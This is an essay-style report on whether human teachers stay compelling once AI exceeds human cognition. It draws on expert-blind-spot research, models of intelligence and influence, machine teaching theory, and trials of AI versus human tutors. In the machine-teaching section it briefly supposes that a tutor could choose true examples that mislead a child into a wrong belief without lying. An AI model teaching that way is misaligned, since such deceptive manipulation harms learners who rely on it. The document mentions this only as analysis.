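# Whether humans can remain a compelling source of instruction once AI greatly exceeds human cognitive ability

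## The question and what it assumes

People learn most of what they know from other people, such as parents, schoolteachers, coaches, older colleagues and textbook writers. They listen partly because the teacher knows more than they do. But hardly anyone learns algebra from a leading mathematician, and few pupils mind, so there must be other reasons. A teacher may also explain well, remember being a beginner, care how the pupil gets on, and show the pupil how an adult behaves when stuck. AI systems already know more than any schoolteacher across most subjects, and they may eventually exceed every human at nearly every kind of thinking. Which of the other reasons for learning from a person would then remain?

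Nathan Heath asked in a 2026 essay on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI and its risks, whether humans will remain "a compelling source of instruction" for other humans once superintelligence exists. Heath has a background in the social sciences and humanities and came to the field by testing AI models before their release. The essay also asks whether a person could still, as a "learned but wiser peer", pass on humility and curiosity, which rarely appear on a syllabus. If a machine that was always right about calculus took over the calculus lessons, it would still be unclear whether anyone had taught the student to enjoy a hard problem or to admit a mistake.

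Heath's picture of good teaching is Raphael's *School of Athens*, the Vatican fresco of about 1510 that gathers the philosophers of ancient Greece under one roof. Plato walks through the crowd as a human being, not an intellectual deity. Heath could have drawn more support from the fresco. Raphael shows Plato walking and talking with Aristotle, who came to Athens as his student, stayed about twenty years, and eventually caught up with him and disagreed with him on central matters. Lower down, a geometer whom many viewers take for Euclid bends over a slate with a pair of compasses while a few young students crowd round to follow. They can see roughly how far ahead of them the geometer is.

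Heath thinks a superintelligence might still be able to impart knowledge despite the cognitive gap, but finds it hard to imagine one sitting down with a student after school and sympathising over a calculus problem the student can't solve. In Heath's view, great teachers differ from good ones in that they "get us". Heath thinks curiosity would probably survive, and worries more that students would come to worship such a teacher and that hierarchy would replace apprenticeship. The essay presents these as raw thoughts and reaches no verdict.

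Heath assumes that a superintelligence would teach honestly and at a price ordinary people could afford, and that people would still want to learn things a machine could do for them. Both assumptions are easy to grant for the sake of argument. Heath also assumes that human teachers now pass on humility and curiosity, but readers may want evidence for this, given their own experience of lessons. If human teachers seldom do so, less would be lost if machines replaced them.

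### How large the gap would be

Superintelligence, or ASI, loosely means an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Heath uses a more exact definition from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a model for forecasting how fast AI might automate its own development. Under this definition, an ASI leads the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

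If the median professional in a field is at 0 and the best human is at 1, the ASI is at 3, because it leads the best human by twice as much as the best human leads the median professional. The forecasters also define an earlier milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That AI would be at about 1, roughly a third of the way from the median professional to the ASI.

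The unit behind these numbers is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely a population spreads around its average. To place an AI, the forecasters imagine drawing people without limit from the process that produced the relevant population, as if from parallel Earths. They find the fraction *p* of those people whom the AI outperforms, and then ask how many standard deviations above the median a person would have to stand on a bell curve to outperform the same fraction. Call that number *s*. The AI counts as an ASI when

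*s*(ASI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median professional)].

If the best person in a field is one in a million, that person stands about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, and the ASI would stand at about 14.3. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10^45 gets that high, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived. In a smaller field, where the best person is one in a thousand, the ASI would stand at about 9.3. The size of the step from 0 to 1 therefore depends on the field.

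The "median professional" is also an idealisation. AI Futures Project uses the term for the median performer if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained professionally for the task. Without that adjustment, the standard would vary with the size and skill of each profession.

This definition of superintelligence is about as precise as any, but it leaves out much that a student would want to know. It measures rarity, so a score of 3 does not mean three times as good at anything, and some tasks leave no room to improve on the best human. No person or AI can play noughts and crosses at level 3, because any careful adult already plays it perfectly. Teaching long division to a ten-year-old might be a little like that. If how fast the child learns depends mostly on the child, a vastly cleverer tutor would do only a little better than a very good human one. But there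 may also be much better ways to teach it that no human has found, and we can't tell from the definition which is the case.

The scale also leaves out the learner. Its zero is a trained professional, and most students are well below that. For a beginner at −2, the ASI is 5 steps away, but the best human, 3 steps away, was already very far ahead. Most working teachers are much nearer to 0 than to 1 in the subject they teach. Ordinary instruction happens at the bottom of the scale, between people who are not especially far apart, and it worked well there without the best humans doing the teaching.

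The hardest gap to fill in the definition is which tasks count, since "virtually all" allows exceptions without naming them. In its working version, AI Futures Project asks whether the AI, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States at the required level. Online tutoring is a remote job. If it falls within the 95%, then an ASI tutors better than the best human tutor by definition, and the only reasons left to learn from a person are ones other than skill at tutoring. There may be several such reasons. A human teacher was once a beginner and is the same kind of creature as the student, but neither of these is a task, so no score on the scale could include them. Whether caring about a student is a task is less clear. Much of the disagreement about human teachers depends on how much of teaching people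 count as a cognitive task.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI has passed human experts in many fields, but no system yet meets the definition in all of them. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He produced it with Anthropic's model Claude and released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The proof takes up more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, the programmer geohot (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest Astra model often writes small blocks of code better than he would, and that one of Google's Gemini models beats him at low-level code for graphics chips. AI does less well at ordinary office work.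 For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. Hong (2026) then tested their successors and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Anthropic's latest public model "almost" a match for most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, though it still falls well behind people in some important areas. The AI Futures forecasters' *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) still treats ASI as a future milestone, while *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports on experts who think it may arrive as soon as 2027.

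Because AI ability is uneven, a student may have an AI tutor that is better than every human in one subject and worse than a decent professional in the next. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured this unevenness with tests adapted from human psychology, scoring models against a well-educated adult, a far lower bar than ASI. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model that year, got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Later models have done much better, but their abilities are still uneven. Students of Go and chess have faced this report's question for years, because machines already play both games far better than any human.

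### The more capable peer

The classic account of why a more advanced partner helps comes from Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who died in 1934 and whose work reached many English readers through the 1978 collection *Mind in Society*. Vygotsky objected to measuring children only by what they can do alone. He imagined two ten-year-olds who both solve problems alone at the level of an average eight-year-old. With some help, such as a leading question or the first step of a solution, one can solve problems at the level of a twelve-year-old, but the other only at the level of a nine-year-old. The children are therefore not in the same position, even though they tested the same. Vygotsky called the distance between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help the zone of proximal development. The help may come from an adult or from what he called "more capable peers". He argued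 that children will soon be able to do alone what they can now do with help.

The zone belongs to the learner, and Vygotsky set an upper limit on the task but none on the partner. In one of his examples, a child who is struggling with a sum may see the solution at once when a teacher works it on the blackboard, but will not follow a problem in higher mathematics however often the same teacher repeats it. The zone therefore supports Heath less than it first seems to, although a being at 3 on the scale is not the slightly more advanced peer who pulls the learner along. On this reading, a superintelligence could be an excellent partner if it found the right problem and gave the right amount of help, as adults already do for children across a very large gap.

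Heath could also use Vygotsky's claim that children's higher mental abilities appear first between people and only afterwards inside the child. For instance, a child argues with others before learning to weigh reasons silently. If so, the child learns not only the next step of a solution from a partner but also some of the partner's way of working, including what the partner does after getting stuck or finding a mistake. It would then matter a good deal whether the partner ever gets stuck on anything the child can understand. Vygotsky had no reason to consider a partner who never does, and we can't tell from his theory alone how much the child would lose.

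### Two senses of "compelling"

Calling a teacher compelling can mean that learners have good reason to learn from that teacher, or that they actually choose to. The two often differ. Learners may, for example, choose a fluent quack over a careful lecturer with a flat voice. Superhuman AI tutors could widen the gap in either direction. Students might leave human teachers because AI tutors are always patient and available, and lose something they had good reason to keep. Or they might stay with human teachers out of habit, or because the law requires them to attend school, long after AI had become better in every way that matters for their learning.

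Each sense calls for different evidence. A trial that measures what students know at the end of term gives some evidence of what they have good reason to choose. Enrolments and what students do voluntarily show what they actually choose. "People will always want a human teacher" is a prediction about choice, and even if it comes true, it does not show that people are right to want one.

Neither sense requires the human to be the best source available. A student can reasonably learn from the second-best source if it offers something the best one lacks. But a student's time is limited. Most fifteen-year-olds could never study with the world's best mathematician, so their ordinary teachers did not have to compete with her. A cheap superhuman tutor would be available to everyone, so an hour with a human teacher would have to be at least as valuable as the hour with the machine that it replaced.

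Whether humans can remain a compelling source of instruction depends on which part of teaching is meant, since AI's greater cognitive ability may help with some parts and not others.

1. Explaining means getting a learner from what they already grasp to what they don't. Finding an answer is a different skill. The Riemann proof, as TechSpot reported in *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), is unreadable to humans.
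2. Being believed matters because learners take most of what they learn on trust, and a source that is right more often seems to deserve more of it. The machine's advantage looks most direct here.
3. Being wise includes judging what is worth learning in the first place. It is far from obvious that this is one more cognitive task on which an AI climbs from 0 to 3.
4. Being someone like the learner is a matter of history and kind. A teacher who once failed the same exam is some evidence that a person like the student can pass it.
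5. Arousing curiosity is something AI can already do for some people. Heath, no physicist, asked a model to show relativity in the sort of diagrams physicists use, and came away wanting to learn about the mathematics of black holes. A tutor with every answer ready could also close a question before the student had spent any time wondering about it.
6. Teaching humility means getting learners to recognise the limits of what they know and to accept correction. Students might well feel small beside a superintelligence, but someone can feel small and go on being stubborn about their own mistakes.

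## Whether a teacher can be too far ahead to explain well

People who have done something for years often explain it badly. A child working out 84 ÷ 6 has to think about each step and can usually describe the steps afterwards, while an adult who is good at arithmetic just sees 14. Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001), in *Expert Blind Spot*, attribute much of this difficulty to steps becoming automatic with long practice. Novices work slowly and deliberately, so they remember their steps and can describe them. Experts who think aloud often have no memory of the steps to report, and can leave one out without noticing.

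*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports how much three experts left out when teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open an airway. Researchers filmed them and compared what they said with a list of 46 steps drawn from interviews with three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 71% of the facts a trainee needed, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. The sample is small, but they were teaching at the time and presumably trying to be complete. Experts can supply some of what they omit if someone else questions them. When interviewers prompted them with structured questions, the share of steps they described rose from 44% to 66%. Lessons built on such interviews seem to work well. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis that found a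 large effect on learning, about 0.87 of a standard deviation.

Experts also misjudge what beginners find hard. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge, or, in teaching, the expert blind spot. Nathan and colleagues describe a study in which 105 American teachers ranked arithmetic and algebra problems from easiest to hardest for their pupils. Some problems were equations, and others asked similar questions in words. Ninth-graders who had finished a year of algebra solved over half of the verbal problems and fewer than 30% of the equations. The 39 high-school teachers had expected equations to be easiest, because they thought a pupil would have to turn a story into an equation before solving it. Their ranking had no correlation with the pupils' results. The 30 middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect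 agreement.

Nathan and Petrosino's *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* (2003) found that, among 48 trainees, those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that pupils must master equations before they can solve story problems. This held whatever programme they were on and whatever they planned to teach, which suggests that middle-school teachers' views don't just reflect the sort of pupil they know. Nathan and colleagues blame the same mistake for the failure of the "New Math", a curriculum that American academics built in the 1950s around set theory and number theory. Its designers expected pupils to understand the subject once they saw its logical structure, as students did at university.

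A simple formula shows why a very large gap looks worrying. Suppose an expert, asked how many beginners can solve a problem, mixes the true answer with the expert's own experience:

estimate = *w* × (expert's success rate) + (1 − *w*) × (beginners' success rate).

The weight *w* measures how much the curse of knowledge biases an expert's guess. If *w* is 0.2, an expert who always solves a problem will guess that 44% of beginners can solve it when only 30% can. The error is *w* times the gap between the expert's success rate and the beginners', so for a given *w*, a wider gap means a larger error.

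On school material, though, the gap stops growing once the expert can solve every problem. A maths teacher can already do that on a ninth-grade test, so by this formula a superintelligence would judge ninth-graders no worse than the teacher does. But how the expert solves the problems probably matters too, since the middle-school and high-school teachers could presumably all solve them, and those with more mathematics still judged worse. A superintelligence might use methods even further from a pupil's own.

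*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) suggests that experts misjudge what others know because they have lost a useful clue about what is difficult, rather than because they can't set their own knowledge aside. In the first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what percentage of other people would know each one without studying it. They went through the questions three times. As they learned the answers, they got worse at estimating how many others would know them and at telling the hard questions from the easy ones, even though they relied less on their own experience. In the first round, a student who struggled to remember a capital city could infer that other people would struggle too, but learning the answer removed that clue. When Tullis and Feder got people to rely less on their own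 knowledge, the estimates did not improve. They also cite earlier studies in which neither warnings nor rewards and punishments reduced the bias.

If this is right, having once been a beginner helps a teacher explain things less than one might expect, because the teacher can no longer tell from memory what was hard. The teacher needs other evidence of where beginners go wrong. Middle-school teachers may pick it up from their pupils, and a machine could get it from records of millions of pupils' mistakes.

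### Whether the best performers give the best advice

Experts may leave things out and still teach better than anyone else, since they have more to teach. In *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) tested this in a series of studies with 8,693 adults. Most played Word Scramble, a game of finding as many words as possible in a grid of letters in 60 seconds. In the first study, as described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice*, more than 1,100 people played three rounds and then said whose advice they would like. They strongly preferred advice from the best players.

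In the second study, 100 people played six rounds and wrote advice for future players. The best players thought they had given the best advice. Another 2,085 people then played one round, received either no advice or advice from a randomly chosen adviser, and played five more rounds. The advice helped, but the best players' advice helped no more, on average, than anyone else's. A study with darts had a similar result.

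People who received the best players' advice nevertheless thought it had helped them more, although they knew nothing about who had written it. To find out why, Levari and colleagues had two assistants, who did not know the hypothesis, code the advice for seven properties, such as how authoritative, articulate and easy to act on it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people thought the advice was, and it did not correlate with how much the advice actually helped. The best players made more suggestions, and their readers mistook this for better advice.

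These results count against the idea that better performers make better teachers, but they don't show that anyone was too far ahead to explain well, because the best players' advice was no worse than other players'. The gap in skill was also small, far smaller than the gap between a grandmaster and a beginner, because the advisers were ordinary people who had played a word game for a few minutes. Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, adds that the studies measured only short-term gains. Readers may have been able to follow only one good suggestion at a time, and might have benefited from the fuller advice with longer practice. Advice on how to do something also differs from advice on what to do, since a billionaire who can't teach anyone to invest may still know which shares to buy.

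Language models can produce endless fluent suggestions, so a pupil who judges an explanation by its length will tend to overrate a model's explanations. In these studies, the number of suggestions misled people, rather than how well the adviser phrased them, so length looks more dangerous than polish. An AI tutor could avoid the problem fairly easily by giving one suggestion and watching the pupil try it before giving the next. But a company that trained its tutor on pupils' ratings might end up with one that gives longer lists, since pupils would rate those more highly.

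A pupil also has to combine good advice with their own judgement. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that advice almost always improved people's decisions, and that in most conditions they did better than the adviser. They still fell short of the best possible combination of the adviser's judgement and their own. The paper argues that as AI makes good advice plentiful, combining it well becomes the main difficulty.

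### How clever is too clever for the audience

In *Abstracts 1-199*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton summarises four models, first published in 1985, of how a person's intelligence affects their influence over a group. Three of them imply that someone can be too intelligent for the people around them. Let *z* be how many standard deviations a person's intelligence is above the group's average, and let Φ(*z*) be the share of the group below that level if intelligence follows a bell curve.

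In the first model, influence is Φ(*z*), the share of the group who are less intelligent. More intelligence always increases influence, but by less and less. On the scale Simonton used, where the average IQ is 100 and a standard deviation is 16 points, a person with an IQ of 100 is more intelligent than 50% of the group, a person with 116 is more intelligent than 84%, and a person with 132 is more intelligent than 98%.

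The second model adds a limit on comprehension. It assumes that people can follow someone at most about one standard deviation above them, so the share of the group who are less intelligent than that person but can still follow them is Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1). This share peaks at 38% when *z* = 0.5, an IQ of 108.

The third model subtracts the people who are more intelligent than the speaker and can pick holes in what the speaker says:

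influence = [Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)].

The first bracket is comprehension and the second is criticism. As a speaker's intelligence rises above the group's average, the speaker loses some listeners but loses critics faster, so the rise helps at first. For a bell curve, the peak is at *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.19, which agrees with Simonton's figures of 1.2 standard deviations and an IQ of 119. At the peak, about 31% of the group can follow the speaker and 12% can criticise. The fourth model lets the average differ from group to group, so the best leader for a cleverer group is also cleverer, with an IQ 8 to 20 points above the group's average, depending on the version.

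Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) tested the prediction on middle managers in multinational companies in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* Subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated 379 managers, 171 of whom had full data, including a 12-minute intelligence test. Antonakis and colleagues took the subordinates' average IQ to be about 106 and added 1.2 standard deviations (18 points) to predict a peak at 124. On eight of the ten measured styles of good leadership, ratings rose with the manager's intelligence, peaked at an IQ of about 120, and then fell. The difference between 120 and 124 was within sampling error.

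The falling part of the curve is based on few people. Given the spread of scores, only about 40 of the 171 managers can have been above the peak, and about ten above a test score of 35, or an IQ of roughly 130. The paper also gives two different slopes at a score of 35, first −0.37 and then −0.61. The first is probably correct, because the slope of this kind of curve changes at a steady rate, and the paper's other values (0.55 at a score of 23 and zero at about 30) imply a slope near −0.39 at 35.

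The ratings also measured how good the managers seemed, which may differ from how good they were. Antonakis and colleagues stress this distinction and cite American presidents as an example. Estimates of presidents' intelligence correlate at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance, but the brightest presidents entered office with the narrowest margins. Sternberg, who studied problem-solving groups at Yale, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence, Social Skills* that the rest of a group may not recognise or accept what a much cleverer member has to say. A very clever teacher could therefore be worth learning from and still not be compelling, because people might not choose to listen.

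Taken literally, the model implies that fewer than one person in 10^39 would be close enough in intelligence to follow a superintelligence 14.3 standard deviations above the average, the level that one reading of the definition gives. But Antonakis and colleagues state that the comprehension limit assumes leaders don't simplify what they say. A leader who did might sound condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. If a leader could simplify without putting anyone off, they note, comprehension would stop mattering and the first model would apply again, in which more intelligence never hurts. Simplifying is a large part of a teacher's job, and a tutor alone with one pupil has no other listeners who might find the explanation unsophisticated.

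### Cleverer teachers in real schools

Research on schools is more relevant to the question because it measures what pupils learn. *The Value of Smarter Teachers* (Hanushek, Piopiunik and Wiederhold, 2019) compared teachers' scores on tests of adult skills with pupils' results across 31 countries. To remove many other differences between countries, it checked whether the same pupils did better in maths than in reading where teachers were stronger in maths than in reading. Pupils scored roughly 0.10 to 0.15 of a standard deviation higher for each standard deviation increase in teacher skill.

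In *One Size Fits All?* (2016), Grönqvist and Vlachos reported a less encouraging result from Sweden. Teachers with higher cognitive ability widened the gap between strong and weak pupils, while teachers with better social abilities narrowed it. The study measured these abilities using scores from the tests that Swedish men took when they enlisted for military service.

Both findings could be true, because an average can rise while the weakest pupils gain nothing or even lose. The Swedish pattern roughly fits Simonton's comprehension limit, under which the pupils closest to the teacher in ability would follow best. A more ordinary explanation is that a teacher with 25 pupils has to pitch the lesson at some level, and a clever teacher may pitch it at the pupils who respond. A private tutor wouldn't have that problem. Neither study includes a teacher far outside the normal human range, so neither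 provides much direct evidence about a superintelligence.

### Choosing examples for a known learner

The limits described so far arise when teachers understand beginners poorly. Machine teaching, a branch of computer science, studies what a teacher could do with a perfect understanding of the learner. The teacher knows the right answer and exactly how the learner draws conclusions from examples, and chooses examples that lead the learner to that answer.

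Suppose a child has to learn the minimum length at which an angler may keep a fish, which is 62 cm. Fish range from 0 to 100 cm, and the teacher may only show the child fish and say "keep" or "throw back". The child's estimate should end up within 0.1 cm of the limit, a thousandth of the range. If the fish are picked at random, this takes something like 1,000 examples, according to *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018). A teacher who knows the limit needs only two. *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (2021) places one example half the permitted error below the limit and the other half the permitted error above it, so the teacher says "throw back" for a 61.95 cm fish and "keep" for a 62.05 cm fish. Any rule that fits both examples puts the limit between them. To get the child within 0.001 cm, the teacher still needs only two fish, but they must be closer in length.

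Computer scientists call the smallest number of examples needed to teach a concept its teaching dimension, which here is two. According to *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020), there can be an arbitrarily large gap between the number of examples a learner needs from a well-informed teacher and the number it needs when the examples are random.

Now suppose the teacher doesn't realise that the child judges length by eye and can't see a difference of a millimetre. The two fish look identical to the child, so when the teacher says to keep one and throw the other back, the child may reasonably conclude that length doesn't matter. This child needs two fish that differ more in length, say 42 cm and 82 cm, and will get the limit exactly right if they guess halfway between.

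But a more cautious child might keep only fish at least as long as the shortest one the teacher has approved. After seeing the same two fish, this child would put the limit at 82 cm, 20 cm too high. The first pair would have brought the cautious child to within 0.05 cm of the true limit. The teacher knows the fishing rules perfectly in every case, and all the errors come from the teacher's mistake about the child.

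The same holds more generally. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) shows that the examples a teacher needs depend on the kind of learner. A learner who keeps in mind every rule that fits the examples can never settle on exactly 62 cm, however many fish the teacher shows, while one who always picks the halfway point can do it after two. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) sets out the teacher's task as choosing a set of examples *D* to make

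teaching risk + λ × teaching cost

as small as possible. The risk is the distance between the right answer and what the learner concludes from *D*, the cost is the trouble of using those examples, and λ says how much the trouble matters. How clever the teacher is appears nowhere in the formula. Cleverness helps the teacher to know the answer, to know the learner, and to find the best *D*, which in 2019 was still an unsolved problem in general even for a learner whose workings were known.

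The survey also mentions versions in which one set of examples must serve several learners. A teacher with both children in the class would have to compromise, perhaps with fish of 58 cm and 66 cm, and neither child would get the best lesson. A machine that taught each child separately could give each the right pair.

*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) suggests using this theory to design lessons for people, with a model of the student from cognitive psychology. The model is the weak point, because nobody can write down how a ten-year-old learns, and the child changes during the lesson. A teacher has to work it out by asking questions and watching for mistakes. The paper also points out that the same mathematics describes an adversary who picks examples to mislead. A tutor could mislead the cautious child into believing the limit is 82 cm without lying,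 since the rules do require throwing back the 42 cm fish and allow keeping the 82 cm one.

### What a superintelligence would know about beginners

Predicting what a pupil will find hard is a cognitive task, so unless it is one of the exceptions the definition allows, the curse of knowledge is no reason to expect a superintelligence to explain things poorly. The best argument for an exception, that a human teacher can imagine being the pupil and a machine can't, looks weak. People get worse at imagining being a beginner as they learn, and the trainees with the most mathematics were the worst judges of what pupils needed.

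The argument that a teacher can be too far ahead to explain well is stronger against the uneven AI systems that come before superintelligence, since one of them could be superhuman at algebra but mediocre at seeing why a child is stuck on it. Such a tutor would fully share the expert's blind spot and would give long explanations that pupils overrate. Trials with real pupils can show how far today's AI tutors have this problem.

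Even a teacher who understands the learner perfectly is limited by what the learner is able to think. Suppose the true rule is to keep fish between 62 cm and 90 cm, and the child has only ever considered minimum lengths. No selection of fish will teach the child this rule until the teacher gets across that a rule can set a maximum too. That takes a minute, but there may be no quick way to explain some of what a superintelligence knows, starting from what people already understand. The blog post *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors* calls learning from a model at tasks where it outperforms people "AI pedagogy". One of the open questions it lists is how to turn the model's internal representations into concepts that a human can grasp. Its author had just finished a project on whether current methods for looking inside models help people and AI work together, and concluded that the methods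 "aren't very useful". Researchers got more encouraging results when they tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any of them.

An AI that is too far ahead to explain well would be an obstacle mainly to learning new discoveries, such as a proof too long for anyone to read, and hardly to learning long division or school algebra, which millions of people already know. A human teacher would first have to learn the new discoveries from the AI. Someone who had only just managed to understand one might be unusually good at explaining it to the next person, at least until it began to seem obvious.

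## How AI tutors compare with human teachers in trials

Nobody seems to have run the most direct comparison, which would give some students only a human teacher and others only an AI tutor, and follow both groups for years. Usually every student has a human teacher and some also have an AI tutor, which can show whether the AI helps but not whether students could do without the teacher. A few trials compare an AI with a person, mostly for about an hour, and one compared human tutors working alone with human tutors who checked an AI's messages. The AI tutors were far from superintelligent, the longest trial lasted two school years, and nearly all the trials measured success by test scores. *AI Tutors in Higher Education* is unusual in also covering students' interest and their confidence in their own ability. None of the trials measured whether students became humbler, or whether they stayed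 curious after the lessons ended.

Researchers usually report results in standard deviations of students' scores. A gain of 0.26, for instance, takes a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average gain from human tutoring programmes at about 0.3.

### AI tutors against human ones

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, in 2,383 adults, mostly aged 18 to 23. For an hour, some typed to one of 13 AI tutors, some had a live video call with an expert human tutor, and a control group watched educational videos on other subjects. Everyone took a new test straight afterwards. The AI tutors' students gained 6.2 percentage points more than the control group, or between one and a half and two extra right answers out of 27.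 The human tutors' students gained 0.6 points more than the AI tutors' students, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers call the two kinds of tutoring equivalent, but their test allowed a difference of up to 4.1 points, more than half the total gain from an hour of tutoring. The results would also have passed a stricter test, since the 90% confidence interval runs from 2.2 points worse than the human tutors to 1.0 point better. At the low end of that range, the AI tutors would lose about a third of the benefit. The AI tutors did relatively worse on the verbal half of the test, where the human tutors had the highest average gain and the researchers could not establish equivalence. The trial had far fewer human lessons than AI ones (135 transcripts against 1,971), and no group worked through practice questions without a tutor, so practice may explain some of the gain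 in both groups.

More powerful AI tutors did not clearly teach better. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, cost about seven cents for the whole session and matched the human tutors within the same lenient margin. GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $21, twenty times as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash, and produced roughly the same gain. Its slowness may be one reason, as it typically took 31 seconds to reply. Students with faster tutors sent more messages, and in the maths sessions those who sent more messages did more correct practice and gained more. A superintelligence could presumably reply at once. But GRE questions are easy for most current models, so teaching people to answer them may be a task, like noughts and crosses, on which greater intelligence soon stops helping.

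Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard found a larger difference in autumn 2023, though they compared the AI with a class rather than a private tutor. Fewer than 200 introductory physics students studied one topic in class and another in their rooms with a tutor built on ChatGPT. They learned more than twice as much from the AI tutor, and in less time, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*.

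Whether the gain doubled depends on how it is calculated. Kestin's team subtracted the median first-test score of all students, 2.75, from each group's median final score, which gave gains of 1.75 points for the AI lessons and 0.75 for the class. An independent re-analysis with the same title as the original paper, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2026), compared each student's final score with that student's own first score. The median gain was then about 30% larger with the AI, at 1.58 points against 1.21. The re-analysis also fitted a statistical model and reported an AI advantage of about 20%, but this is a percentage of the final score, most of which students had before the lesson. In the same model, a student who started at 2.75 would gain about 1.5 points from the AI and 0.85 from the class, which is 1.8 times as much. The advantage looks real on all of these measures,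 and "more than double" is the highest estimate.

A good deal of human teaching went into this AI tutor. Kestin gave it the correct solutions and the feedback notes he had prepared for his own class, which presumably reflected years of watching students get stuck. He also told it to keep messages to a few sentences and to give away one step at a time. The result therefore owes as much to an experienced teacher's knowledge of beginners, delivered one to one, as to the model. Kestin did not want the tutor to replace the class. He told the Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, that the AI was good at introducing new material and weaker where a teacher has to know the particular student. He was judging 2023's models, and a tutor that remembered every past lesson might not have the same weakness.

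*Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three trials of training in a physical skill, with 281 medical students who had never operated. Each trial had an AI tutor, a human expert and a control group. In one trial of 124 students, there was no significant difference between the AI and the expert. In another, of 70 students, those taught by the AI performed better. Matching a human expert may be easier here than it sounds, because surgeons who teach an emergency airway operation leave out most of what a trainee needs to know.

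Experienced teachers also tend to like what AI tutors write. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang et al., 2025), 35 people with teaching experience judged a total of 210 pairs of written conversations about school maths problems. In each pair, one tutor was a person and the other was a program built on GPT-4, but the judges did not know that an AI was involved. They preferred the program for its empathy, its conciseness and the way it helped without giving away the answer. On empathy, 80% of the judges chose the program more often than they chose the human. The program was also rated slightly better at holding the pupil's interest, but the difference was not significant.

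However, a language model played the pupil in every conversation, so the study could not show whether real pupils would feel encouraged or learn anything. The researchers also kept only the first five turns of each conversation, and a real pupil may not lose patience until later. Judges' opinions of teaching are also an uncertain guide to how much it helps, and readers overrated the word-game advice in the same way. In *StudentBench*, expert tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and some models they judged poor still taught students as much as the human tutors did.

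### Human tutors checking an AI

In one trial, human tutors changed a lot of what an AI wrote to pupils. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools that use Eedi, an online maths platform. When some of these pupils got a question wrong, the platform opened a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, chosen at random. The other pupils got a hint written in advance. Seventeen qualified tutors took part, and one of them approved, edited or replaced each LearnLM message before the pupil saw it.

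The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they changed only a character or two, usually an emoji. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Their most common reason for editing, in 44.3% of edits, was pacing. The researchers had told LearnLM to lead pupils to the answer with questions, and it kept asking them after pupils had had enough. One tutor described a child who had the right answer, got another question about why it was right, and asked, "Can I go now?" Pacing edits came to about 410 messages, or one draft in nine, which would otherwise have gone to children who were close to giving up. Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone, for example to greet a pupil whom the tutor had helped before.

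With a human tutor checking its messages, LearnLM did at least as well as the tutors alone. When pupils retried the same question right after getting help, 93.0% of LearnLM's pupils got it right, compared with 91.2% of the human tutors' pupils and 65.4% of those who had only a hint. On the first question of the next topic, which pupils answered without help, the figures were 66.2%, 60.7% and 56.2% respectively. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over the human tutors on that question is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 ahead. The trial's analysis gives a 93.6% probability that the lead is real.

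The human tutors' advantage over a written hint fell from 26 points on the retry to less than 5 on the next topic. An immediate test can therefore make any tutoring look more effective than it is. This is a reason for caution about *StudentBench* and the Harvard trial, which both tested students straight after the lesson.

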